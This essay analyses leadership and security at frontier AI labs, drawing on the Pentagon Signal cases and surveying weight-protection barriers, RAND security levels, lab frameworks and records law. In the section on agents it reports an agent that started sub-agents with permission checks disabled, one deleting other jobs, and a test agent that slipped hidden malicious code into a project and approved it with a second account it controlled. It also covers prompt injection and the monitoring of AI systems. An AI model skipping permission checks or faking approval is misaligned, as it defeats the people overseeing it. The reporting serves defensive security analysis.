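In 2021 the inspector general recommended that the secretary of defense take appropriate action over Goldstein's use of Signal. The office later recorded the recommendation as closed without describing the action. In 2025 the same office made no recommendation about Hegseth's conduct. Both men had used Signal for official business in violation of the same instruction, but only Hegseth is known to have sent the times of an air strike.

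The inspector general's office treated Hegseth's conduct as part of a department-wide problem, but it later described Goldstein's conduct the same way. A simpler explanation for the difference between the two cases is that Goldstein had a superior in the department and Hegseth does not. Inspectors general do not impose punishments, so any penalty was up to President Trump, as Defense One's *Hegseth broke rules, DODIG concludes* (2025) pointed out.

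Senior officials may instead get a training course. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) recommended tailored training for political appointees, generals, admirals and civilian executives on using mobile devices and apps within the rules, and the inspector general was satisfied with the acting chief information officer's response. The training could help an appointee new from a private company, but it would do much less for someone who knows the rules and doesn't expect consequences for breaking them.

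Members of Congress said that a junior soldier would have faced much harsher treatment than Hegseth, but they didn't compare his treatment with actual cases. People in the lower ranks can become cynical even without such a comparison. If they believe that the rule applies only to them, they have less reason to respect it and a strong reason to hide their own mistakes.

Hegseth has also tried to make complaints harder to pursue. In September 2025, while the inspector general was still investigating him, he told senior officers that the complaints process had been "weaponized". Defense One reported that his guidance to the heads of the military services included a higher threshold for opening investigations and a system for tracking "serial complainants". By December he had issued such orders only for the services' own inspectors general, not for the office investigating him.

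The Goldstein case gives some support to Hegseth's worry about complaints. Thirty complaints led to an investigation that took about a year, and the main accusation failed. But without them, nobody would have searched Goldstein's messages, and his use of Signal might never have been discovered. The self-signed waivers were discovered after another hotline complaint, in January 2023. Screening out every weak accusation against managers would probably have prevented the Goldstein investigation.

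Corporate compliance officers disagree about how much punishment achieves. *There Is No Quick Fix* draws on interviews with 21 of them, who deal with misconduct of all kinds, not just security. Eighteen brought up sanctions without prompting, and 17 brought up role models and leadership. None thought that punishing employees was a suitable first step, though all 18 wanted the option. Four thought that sanctions deter others, particularly a dismissal or a penalty for a manager, and four doubted it. One said that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. Research on companies' internal penalties is rather limited, according to the study, so these are mainly practitioners' impressions. If certainty does matter more, a lab would do better with a mild penalty that it also applies to its executives than with a harsh one that it waives for them.

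### Research on managers and compliance

The evidence that staff copy their managers is weaker than one might expect. Kraushaar and Bohnet-Joschko (2025), in *The Role of the Organization in Promoting Information Security–Related Behavior*, analysed survey answers from 281 junior doctors in German hospitals. The doctors rated the quality of leadership at work, how engaged they felt in their jobs and how well they complied with information security rules.

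Doctors who rated their leaders higher reported slightly better compliance. The standardised effect was 0.086, so a doctor who rated leadership one standard deviation higher would report compliance less than a tenth of a standard deviation higher. The effect was indirect, in that doctors with better leaders were more engaged in their work and engaged doctors reported somewhat better compliance. Communication about information security had an indirect effect of 0.192, more than twice as large, through doctors' awareness of risks and rules. The corresponding effect of training was 0.096. Hospitals might therefore gain more from explaining security clearly than from improving leadership in general, although leaders presumably do some of the explaining.

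The survey covered leadership in general, not whether the boss followed security rules, so it can't show what happens when a boss breaks them. It also relied on doctors to report their own conduct, and collected those reports at the same time as their ratings of the boss. A doctor who is happy at work may rate both highly, even if neither affects the other. In an earlier paper based on the same survey, Kraushaar and Bohnet-Joschko found that most of the doctors who communicated by smartphone used messaging services that did not comply with European data protection law.

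Other studies measure what employees intend to do, which is even further from what they actually do. Sikolia and Luse (2026), in *Leadership styles and information security policy*, found that leadership affected employees' intention to comply only indirectly, by making them feel more empowered, which meant feeling that their work had meaning, that they were competent and that they had some control over the work. "Transactional" leaders, who set clear expectations and reward people for meeting them, had a larger effect on this feeling than "transformational" leaders, who inspire people with a vision. Xue, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical leadership and employee information security policy (ISP) violation*, found that employees who were emotionally attached to their organisation were less inclined to break security rules, especially where the organisation had a strong security climate.

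Some of the best-known research in the field has the same weakness. *Employee perspectives on safeguarding information* describes a survey of 464 employees, which measured intentions rather than behaviour, and another of 297, which found that deterrents and social norms both influenced compliance. Neither survey could show how a person's behaviour changes after a new manager arrives or an existing one starts cutting corners.

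Interviews address the question more directly, though with few people. In *Exploring the Role of Nursing Ethics in Shaping Information Security Culture*, a nurse said her superior sometimes advised her to borrow colleagues' login details, knowing she had none of her own. An IT expert thought staff would probably borrow credentials if a superior indirectly pressured them to keep working. Another was sure a person would not do so if the superior had forbidden it under all circumstances. If the experts are right, a direct instruction may matter much more than the small effects found in the surveys, because the surveys mostly measured a manager's general style.

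AI labs could study this better than hospitals can, because they have detailed records of who uses which account and who copies what. A lab could check whether account sharing in a team rises or falls after the team gets a new manager, and compare this with teams that kept the same manager. It would need data from many changes of manager before drawing a conclusion. Staff might also reasonably ask who else would see the results.

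### Speed and security at OpenAI

Company leaders decide what to reward mainly through deadlines, budgets and promotions. According to the Reuters report published by AsiaOne, some OpenAI staff were raising security concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and took them to top executives and the board. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. Five people familiar with the matter said that some employees came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security.

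Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that competition was so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

Even a careful leader might choose speed over security. Suppose a new security measure would delay a lab's work by two weeks a year and reduce the yearly chance of a theft from 10% to 5%. If a theft would erase a lead of three months, or 13 weeks, the measure would save the lab an average of 0.65 weeks a year, much less than the two-week delay. A leader who cares only about staying ahead would therefore refuse it. The calculation leaves out the harm that a thief could do to everyone else with the model, which may be greater than the harm to the lab and which the lab mostly wouldn't suffer itself. It also leaves out the chance that rivals would accept the same delay, in which case nobody would fall behind.

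OpenAI has begun to change its approach, two people told Reuters. Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, has taken charge of an initiative to secure the company's internal systems. He reportedly moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work in August. That was before staff found the recording device in the conference room, so the move can't have been a reaction to the discovery.

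If the figure is right, employees would find the reassignment more convincing than a speech, because each engineer who works on security is unavailable for the next product. But the figure comes from one person and doesn't show how many engineers were involved or how long they will stay. Putting the head of product in charge could help or hurt security, because he has the authority to delay a launch but also has the most to lose from a delay.

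When asked about the employees' concerns, OpenAI spokeswoman Elana Widmann said the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions "show that programme doing its job". That may be a fair description of 2026, but it doesn't address the complaint that in earlier years people had warned the leadership and concluded that it had other priorities.

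The employees' account also doesn't show how often leaders at OpenAI rejected specific security proposals, or why. People who lose an internal argument often think that management didn't listen. The report is about OpenAI, so it can't be used to judge how leaders at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI respond to warnings. DePue's argument about competition would apply to all of them, but they could respond to the same pressure differently. A lab whose former employees talk to reporters can also look worse than one whose employees keep quiet.

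### When technical limits bind executives too

One could object that leaders' conduct matters little if the technical limits are good enough. If a lab's systems prevent anyone, including the chief executive, from copying the weights alone, the chief executive could mock the security team and discuss strategy on Signal, and the model would still be safe from that person's carelessness. Such a limit works equally well under a good or a bad leader, so it is more reliable than a leader's good example.

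The objection holds for copying the weights, as long as the limit stays in place. It is much weaker for know-how, because a technical limit can't stop an executive from describing a training method in a private chat. Executives also tend to know more than most employees about how the lab's projects fit together.

Leaders can also bypass or change the limits that apply to them. The Pentagon's ban on phones in secure offices applied to Hegseth, but his staff ran a cable from his suite to his phone so that the phone never had to enter. The directors of the Defense Digital Service had to request waivers from other officials until they began signing their own. A limit binds an executive only if the engineer who maintains it can refuse the executive and keep their job. That is more likely if changes to the limit need approval from someone who doesn't report to the executive.

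Someone also has to build the limits and pay for them. If a senior executive had to decide to move engineers to security at OpenAI, the quality of its technical protection depends partly on what other work its executives are willing to delay. Good limits can make a leader's later conduct less important, but they probably won't exist if the leader never wanted them.

Staff, boards and outside auditors don't have to judge a leader's attitude from speeches. They could look for these signs:

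- Executives have no standing access to the weights. One who needs access for a particular task requests it, and it expires when the task ends. This should cost them little, since running a company rarely involves copying a model.
- The lab logs every exception, with the names of the person who asked and the person who approved it, the reason and an end date. The log includes refusals. If it shows that nobody has ever refused an executive, either the executives make unusually sensible requests or people are afraid of them.
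- The same violation has the same consequences at every rank. A lab could tell its staff each year how many violations it found among managers and other employees, and what it did about them, without giving names.
- People report their own mistakes quickly, and senior people do so too. A director who tells the team "I pasted a token into the wrong channel this morning" makes it easier for a new engineer to admit the same thing.

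An auditor with access to the lab's systems could check the access list and the log of exceptions fairly quickly. Fear of reporting mistakes is harder to measure, because employees who feel it may also be afraid to tell the auditor.

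## Barriers that stop a mistake from reaching the weights

Once Waltz had added the wrong person to the group, no other safeguard kept Goldberg from seeing the strike times. He needed no password, nobody had to approve Hegseth's message before it went out, and Signal delivered it to every member. An AI lab can set up its systems so that a similar mistake gives a stranger only part of what they would need to copy a model. Each barrier stops only some errors, and barriers that look separate can fail for the same reason.

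### Fewer people and smaller compartments

The simplest barrier is to give fewer people access, since an engineer who can't open the weights can't expose them by pasting a token into the wrong chat. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of making a mistake that would let an outsider in. If 500 people have access, the lab has a 39% chance of at least one such mistake in a year, compared with 3% if 30 people do.

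For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and national security agencies. They disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number is very small, perhaps in the low tens. Others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

The number of accounts with access also tends to grow. People keep their old permissions when they change teams, and automated programs have accounts of their own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security push that began in April 2026. Among other things, the push reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing (always-on) access to systems that contain weights or customer data, though the company did not say by how much.

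Need-to-know compartments protect know-how in a similar way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made them the central principle of their advice on protecting insights, because a lab can limit how many places hold a complete insight. If a researcher who works on data cleaning adds the wrong contractor to a channel, the contractor learns about data cleaning but not about the model's architecture.

Compartments are weakest where one person or system spans several of them, such as an executive, a chat system or an internal search tool. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

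### Credentials that stop working

A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in a chat the next day. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that its privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour. Only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems containing weights. The company also rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid.

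A lab can also tie a credential to one device. A chip in the laptop holds a secret key that never leaves it, and the chip must sign a fresh random number from the server at each login. A stranger who copies the credential from a chat doesn't have the chip, so the login fails. This is a good defence against both careless pasting and the use of unapproved channels, because the leaked credential is useless wherever it ends up.

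It fails if the attacker controls the laptop and works from there. It also suits people better than machines, because a training job that runs for six weeks can't stop every hour for somebody to touch a security key. Engineers tend to give such jobs longer-lasting credentials, and exceptions like this accumulate. When Anthropic described its new protections in May 2025, its list of remaining work began with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls".

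Automatic scanners search messages, code and documents for text that resembles a key, to find credentials that have already leaked. Keys are fairly easy to spot when a service starts them all with the same few characters. The best systems cancel a leaked key immediately instead of waiting for someone to read an alert. Scanners miss keys in screenshots and passwords that look like ordinary words. They also can't search a Signal group on employees' own phones. Anthropic didn't include scanning in its February list of ten notable controls, though it may well do it anyway.

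### A second person's approval

Under two-person approval, a stolen or misused account isn't enough to reach the weights. In the version Anthropic described, an employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key and write a justification, and a second person must authorise the request when it is made. The permission then expires automatically.

The rule can catch a stranger using an engineer's account, because the approver may know that the engineer is on holiday. It can also catch an honest mistake. An engineer who wants to copy the model to a less protected cluster for the weekend has to explain this to a colleague, who might ask why.

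As with checks on group membership, a second look at the same familiar name adds little, and approvers can get bored. Suppose 40 engineers each ask for access twice a week. The approvers then see about 4,000 requests a year. If a stranger manages to make a request once every four years, about one request in 16,000 is bad, and few approvers would still be reading carefully when it arrived.

### Limits on data leaving

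An outbound data limit slows the theft of model weights because the files are so large. If a lab lets only one megabyte per second leave the protected systems, a 2-terabyte model takes 23 days to copy, and a compressed 500-gigabyte version takes six. The limit works the same way whether the thief got in through a leaked token, a wrongly added account or a software flaw, so it gives the security team time to notice errors that nobody reported.

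The limit has to apply to the combined traffic from all machines. If each machine may send one megabyte per second, a thief who controls a hundred machines can take the full model in under six hours. A lab also has good reasons to move weights. Anthropic's main models run on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so large transfers to those companies' data centres must sometimes be legitimate, and a thief could try to disguise a copy as one of them. The limit doesn't protect know-how or credentials.

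In 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary" and more experimental than its other measures. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing a model undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had got deep into its systems. Setting the limits also forced Anthropic to learn what data was leaving and why, a benefit it had not expected. By August 2026, it had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so somebody has to allow each exception.

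Decoys can help security staff notice an intruder before the intruder starts copying the weights. Anthropic's plans, published in October 2024, included files of fake model weights (Anthropic, 2026). Nobody has a legitimate reason to open these files, so anyone who does is either an intruder or an engineer who opened them by mistake, and the security team can make a phone call to find out which.

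### Using a model without copying it

Most staff need to use a model but don't need a copy of its weights. A lab can therefore give them access through software that accepts questions or experiments and returns results, but has no command for returning the weights. An engineer who never had a copy can't leave one forgotten in badly protected storage or post a link to it. RAND thought that such interfaces would remove much of the conflict between restricting access for security and widening it for productivity.

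In April 2026, a limit of this kind helped contain a leak at Anthropic. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send questions to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access lasted several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and shut off the access within 90 minutes. The contractors had used a model without permission, but nobody took the weights.

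Some work can't be done through a narrow interface. Researchers studying what happens inside a model want to read its internal numbers, and engineers fixing a crashed training run may need the weight files. Outsiders can also imitate a model by training another one on its answers (distillation). Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the imitation improves substantially at high-risk tasks, according to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Limiting how many questions each account can ask slows distillation.

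An administrator of the computers that run the interface could still read the weights. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping data encrypted in memory while the chip works on it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, though it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

### When barriers fail together

A hypothetical example shows how much the protection from a second approver depends on how often that person wrongly accepts requests. Suppose staff at a lab leak five credentials a year. Half of them still work when a stranger finds them, and a tenth of those belong to accounts that can reach the weights if a second person approves. That leaves 0.25 dangerous leaks a year, or one every four years. If the approver wrongly accepts 5% of the strangers' requests, the lab should expect 0.0125 breaches a year, or one every 80 years. If the approver accepts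 80% under the same written rule, the lab should expect 0.2 breaches a year, or one every five years.

The two approvers could be the same person in different weeks. Suppose the approver misses 5% of bad requests in a normal week and 80% in the rush before a launch. People also make more mistakes when they hurry, so suppose half of the leaks happen during a rush. The approver then misses 42.5% of bad requests on average, and the lab should expect about 0.11 breaches a year, more than eight times the original estimate.

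Adding a second approver helps much less than a test in a quiet week would suggest. In such a test, each approver would miss 5% of bad requests, and the pair should miss only one in 400. During a rush, the pair would miss 64% even if each decided independently, and the lab would still expect 0.08 breaches a year. If both approvers report to the director who wants the access, they may not decide independently, and the second signature could add almost no protection.

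An outbound limit that stops 90% of thefts, whether or not anybody is in a hurry, would do far better. Adding it to one approver reduces the expected number of successful thefts from 0.11 to 0.011. In a quiet week the limit misses 10% of thefts, compared with 5% for a human approver, but it doesn't fail for the same reason. The lab loses this advantage if it lifts the limit before every launch to move files faster.

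The real figures could be much higher or lower than these. But barriers do fail together in practice. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran all its traffic from human feedback vendors, whose workers rate a model's answers, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, this covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged, which might have revealed the gap. A later review of the stored conversations found no evidence of concerning misuse. These filters guard against misuse of a model, not theft of its weights, but a lab could also turn off an access control and its log with a single setting.

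### RAND's five security levels

The levels in RAND's 2024 report have become the common vocabulary for discussing how well a lab protects its weights. RAND defined each by the attackers that a system should be able to stop, and each level includes the measures of the ones below it:

- Security Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once. The lab keeps all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems.
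- Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees. It adds restricted interfaces, approval by more than one person for sensitive actions, and two independent layers of security.
- Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups. Hardware enforces the limit on output, and there are four independent layers.
- Level 5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Weights that aren't in production use stay on a completely isolated network behind eight independent layers. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this.

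The scale doesn't include insiders until level 3, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at level 2. An honest mistake is also hard to place on the scale, because it has no attacker until somebody finds it. The lab can't control whether a bored student or an intelligence service finds a token in a public channel.

RAND presented its lists of security measures as a guide, not a certification standard. It also warned that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. If a less protected copy of the weights exists, a thief can steal it and avoid all the protections around the original.

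In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the scale to algorithmic insights, proposing five matching levels. The lowest two mostly extend ordinary company security, and the third adds formal classification and compartments. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Google uses RAND's numbers in its safety framework, and Anthropic refers to level 4 in its recommendations for the industry.

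*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the security of frontier labs at roughly level 3. This is a commentator's estimate, and it seems too high for protection against insiders, at least at Anthropic.

### What the labs now say they do

Anthropic has published the most detailed list. Besides outbound limits, two-person approval and the controls on credentials and devices, the ten measures in its February report include hardware security keys, a ban on unapproved software on staff computers, restrictions on where anybody can store weights, separation between networks, and central monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the same ten, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six and didn't identify which six. The redaction is defensible because the caveats would help attackers, but outside readers can't tell which four controls work as described.

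Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it claims its current protections for weights, called ASL-3, can stop. It defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, which includes a tired engineer with the right permissions.

Until 14 May 2025, this exclusion was much narrower. The policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's change log (2026). The company widened the exclusion in the same month it published its report on the new protections.

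The exclusion matters less for mistakes than for theft. Staff with access still have to go through two-person approval and outbound limits, and a criminal who finds an employee's token is an outsider, whom the programme is meant to stop. Anthropic doesn't claim that the barriers would hold against an employee trying to get past them. In August it said that no frontier developer could currently stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states.

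Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could cause severe additional harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. This level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's level 2. These may include insider risk teams, background checks and simulated attacks. For a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, Google recommends level 3, which may include measures to prevent one person from getting access alone. It recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, and says the whole industry would have to adopt that level.

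Unlike Anthropic, Google doesn't name a group of insiders as out of scope. In a passage on employees who might misuse its models, it concludes that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now. It follows RAND's goals for each level without adopting the concrete measures, so the word "may" leaves open whether Google requires two-person approval for any particular model. Its actual security could be considerably better than the framework promises, and Google says it often is.

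OpenAI's commitments are harder to compare. In October 2023 it said that it was investing in "insider threat safeguards" and did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside OpenAI and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI did not say, either then or in its 2026 reply to Reuters about its code repositories, how many people can copy the weights, how they get permission, or which insiders, if any, the safeguards don't cover.

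### Promises and independent checks

All of these descriptions come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that can automate research, it recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4, along with controls that would hold even against malicious insiders with the most access, including the chief executive. But Anthropic says it can't commit to this on its own. Its own plans include keeping logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff. The goals in its published roadmap are "not hard commitments", though the company promises to grade its progress in public.

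*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as one. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes a similar complaint about Google's framework, which it finds improved but still reliant on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Anthropic defends its approach by saying its earlier lists of required controls were too rigid. That is plausible because the field changes every few months, but flexible commitments are also easier to meet.

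Anthropic submits to some outside checks. About once a year, it commissions a third party to review whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good. It requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that the company briefs on its risk reports, can request a review of any report, though that review may be private. Anthropic also holds certifications for its general security management, and it said in 2025 that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to the design of its ASL-3 controls.

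Testing a control by trying to break it is more informative. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use. They found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. A similar test of two-person approval would cost little. An outside tester could submit fifty bad requests over a year, some of them just before a launch, and publish the share that approvers accepted. In the example above, changing only that share raised the breach rate from one every 80 years to one every five.

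Outsiders also disagree about what the existing promises cover. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic promises to resist corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, the companies whose data centres run its models. Whether Anthropic keeps that promise depends partly on whether "insider" includes a cloud employee who has physical access to the machines but no permission to use the weights. An auditor would need access to both Anthropic and the cloud company to settle this.

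### Permissions lent to AI agents

Staff now hand many tasks to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out computer work on their own, and often let them use the employee's own permissions. Most employees never use much of their access. An agent with the same access may try all of it within minutes if the task seems to require it, so an overly broad permission from three years ago can start to matter.

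A case at Anthropic shows how this can happen without an attacker. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered none of these agents, so staff found out only because the jobs were missing. The company believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

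An attacker can also mislead an agent by planting instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. In a working draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) argues that nobody knows how to secure such systems completely, and that the best current practice is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. For a lab, this would mean giving each agent its own account with only the permissions it needs for the current task, and revoking those permissions when the task ends.

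A lab's approval rule could fail if it counts two accounts as two people. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested models with live internet access and without their normal safeguards. In one run, an agent submitted a change containing hidden malicious code to an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. Requiring each person to touch a physical security key would make it much harder for an agent to pose as both.

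Monitoring after the fact is a weak defence against mistakes that happen this quickly. One of Anthropic's monitors sampled 0.2% of a category of internal traffic. If it picks actions at random, there is an 18% chance that it checks at least one of an agent's 100 actions. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of agents, but reviewing records afterwards still can't prevent a deletion.

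### What the barriers cost

The main objection to these barriers is that they slow research. RAND found that its experts most disputed the measures at levels 4 and 5 that they expected to damage productivity, collaboration and company culture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect their higher levels to substantially restrict ordinary research practices. Researchers get ideas from colleagues on other projects, so a lab divided into sealed compartments would probably produce fewer ideas. Staff who find the barriers unbearable will also look for ways around them, as the employee with the memory stick did.

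Google recommends only level 2+ for models that greatly help with cyberattacks, partly because it thinks higher security would slow innovation too much, although it accepts that well-resourced states might want these models. It adds that its recommendations will have little social value unless the whole field follows them. If only one lab accepts the slowdown, a thief can still steal a similar model from a competitor.

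Anthropic's 2026 security push gives some idea of how much these barriers can disrupt other work. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of training work, and paused most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. This was a large one-off disruption, but the push covered much more than barriers around the weights, and the company doesn't estimate how much research it lost. Some measures may also be impractical for now. In its roadmap, Anthropic (2026) wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one or two years.

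The objection is much weaker against outbound limits, because few people need to move terabytes out of a protected system. At about four bytes per token, a system that produces 250,000 tokens of text a second sends out only one megabyte per second. Most researchers could work all day without noticing a limit set a little above that. Images, video and transfers between data centres need more bandwidth, but a lab can handle those separately.

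RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on output too. Some thought the limits were incredibly useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to it. Anthropic has kept its limits for more than a year, which suggests they are at least tolerable, though it has an obvious interest in describing its controls favourably. None of this evidence measures the speed of research before and after a barrier was introduced, or how many thefts the barrier prevented.

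Compartments inconvenience nearly every researcher every day, while an outbound limit mostly inconveniences the engineers who move models between data centres. A lab may have only a few dozen of these engineers, and they are among the people whose mistakes could expose the most.

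## Defence secrecy and records rules that do not fit AI companies

The Pentagon protects its secrets with law as well as separate networks and locked rooms. Statutes and presidential orders determine who may classify information, who may see it, how long officials must keep their messages and who may inspect them. An AI lab can copy some of these rules, but others depend on powers only governments have or serve purposes a company doesn't share. Several worked badly even for the Pentagon in the Signal case.

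### Levels, markings and the power to decide

American officials classify information under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The information must also belong to one of eight categories, including military plans, intelligence sources, and scientific or technological matters related to national security.

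An original classification authority first decides whether to classify information and sets a date or event at which the secrecy ends. Other staff then follow a written guide. Central Command's guide treats the movement of aircraft in an operation as Secret, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General. Staff mark the classification level at the top and bottom of each page and beside each paragraph. If the paragraph markings are missing, readers must treat the whole document as classified at the level marked on the page, so the incomplete markings on Kurilla's email meant that readers had to treat more of it as secret.

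These rules worked until the information reached Hegseth. Every page of the copy in his packet was marked, but he claimed "sole discretion" to decide whether the contents needed protection.

The inspector general accepted Hegseth's authority to declassify information, but the executive order and the Pentagon's manual describe only four routes to declassification: a date set when the information is classified, automatic release after 25 years, a review on request, and a systematic review of records. None of these covers an official who decides while writing a message. The manual also requires staff to mark information as declassified before they handle it as unclassified, and the marking shows who authorised the change. Hegseth's message had no such marking. Central Command sometimes declassifies photographs and other details after an operation, but its officials said it doesn't typically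 do so beforehand.

The weak point is that the same person could write the message, decide its contents weren't secret and explain that decision to investigators four months later. The inspector general's report cites no record of the decision from the day of the strikes.

A lab's chief executive may have even more freedom. A company can generally disclose its own secrets whenever it likes, and the chief executive usually acts on its behalf. If the chief executive describes a new training method at a dinner and later says it was no longer sensitive, probably only the board could object, and it may never hear about the dinner. The lab could require anyone who wants to share a protected detail, including the chief executive, to have a second person record the decision first, which would take a few minutes. In a later dispute, the lab could check for the record instead of arguing about whether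 the person had decided beforehand that the detail was no longer sensitive.

### Trade secrets instead of classification

A lab can't classify its weights. Under the executive order, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that somebody produced for it. A frontier model might well count as a technological matter related to national security, but officials normally couldn't classify one that a company built for itself.

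Companies rely on trade-secret law instead. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue anyone who improperly takes, uses or discloses valuable information that the company took reasonable measures to keep secret. If a lab's engineers routinely discuss a training recipe on their private phones, a defendant could argue that the lab never took such measures. If somebody receives a secret by accident, as Goldberg did, using it can still be unlawful if they know, or should know, that it is a trade secret and reached them by mistake. But a lawsuit can't make a recipe secret again after somebody has posted it online.

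The criminal law differs more. Under the Espionage Act, someone entrusted with national defence information can go to prison for up to ten years for exposing it through gross negligence, though prosecutors have rarely used this provision. Trade-secret theft requires intent to benefit someone other than the owner. An officer who carelessly lost a strike plan could therefore, in theory, be committing a crime, but an engineer who exposed a model's weights through carelessness would not be guilty of trade-secret theft.

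Labs probably shouldn't want a law as harsh as the Espionage Act, because the threat of prison would discourage engineers from reporting their own mistakes.

Officials also need a security clearance before they see classified information. Government investigators can interview an applicant's acquaintances, examine foreign contacts and search official files. A lab can check criminal records and previous jobs, usually with the applicant's consent, but it cannot search intelligence files or grant a clearance. If it screened applicants by nationality instead, it would risk breaking discrimination law and losing many of its best researchers.

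A lab can still create its own labels, and two features of the government's system are worth copying. One is the rule that facts that are harmless separately may become secret in combination. For example, prosecutors in the Alfozan case say an internal AI tool helped an engineer work out who would attend which meetings. A lab could restrict what its internal search tools reveal about executives' movements instead of labelling every calendar entry, which would be absurd.

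The other is an end date for each label. Suppose a lab labels 200 documents a month as restricted and never removes a label. After three years it has 7,200 restricted documents, and staff have probably stopped taking the label seriously. If each label lapses after six months unless someone renews it, and staff renew one in ten, the number settles at about 1,330. Some documents would lose their protection too early because their owners forgot to renew the labels, so the lab shouldn't use automatic expiry for any document that could help someone reach the weights.

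Labels also don't protect information that nobody thought to label. The Pentagon has a separate directive on operations security, which requires staff to protect anything that would be useful to an adversary, regardless of its classification. An engineer can apply the same test to a message by asking what a stranger could do with it. The test is imprecise, but it covers an unlabelled fifty-character access token.

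### Copies within 20 days

The 20-day deadline for copying messages from a private account to an official one is part of a wider body of law that includes the Federal Records Act of 1950, which requires agencies to document their decisions and actions.

American Oversight, a nonprofit that seeks government records, sued Hegseth and four other members of the group the day after The Atlantic's first article. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out the rules in *American Oversight v. Hegseth* (2025). All five agencies involved (the Defense, State and Treasury departments, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence) had a written policy with the 20-day deadline. Judge James Boasberg found the policies adequate and noted that they applied equally whether a message was about an office party or an air strike.

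The policies still did not preserve the strike message, which was set to disappear after a week, 13 days before the deadline for copying it. Hegseth could have complied only by copying it much earlier than the rule required. A company that allows disappearing messages but gives staff a few weeks to file records would have the same problem.

The law was also difficult to enforce. Courts can't review an individual official's destruction of records in a suit of this kind, but they can review an agency's policies and its failure to seek help in recovering or protecting records. American Oversight argued that the agency heads' conduct had become the agencies' real policy. Boasberg agreed that their conduct could influence staff, but found too little evidence that it had. He also declined to order the recovery of deleted messages, because American Oversight had itself insisted that they could not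 be recovered.

The judge did order the agency heads to tell the Archivist of the United States about messages from 11 to 15 March that were still at risk, and ordered the Archivist to ask the attorney general to act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Oversight v. Hegseth*. The acting Archivist was Marco Rubio, who was in the Signal group, so he had to seek help saving messages that included his own.

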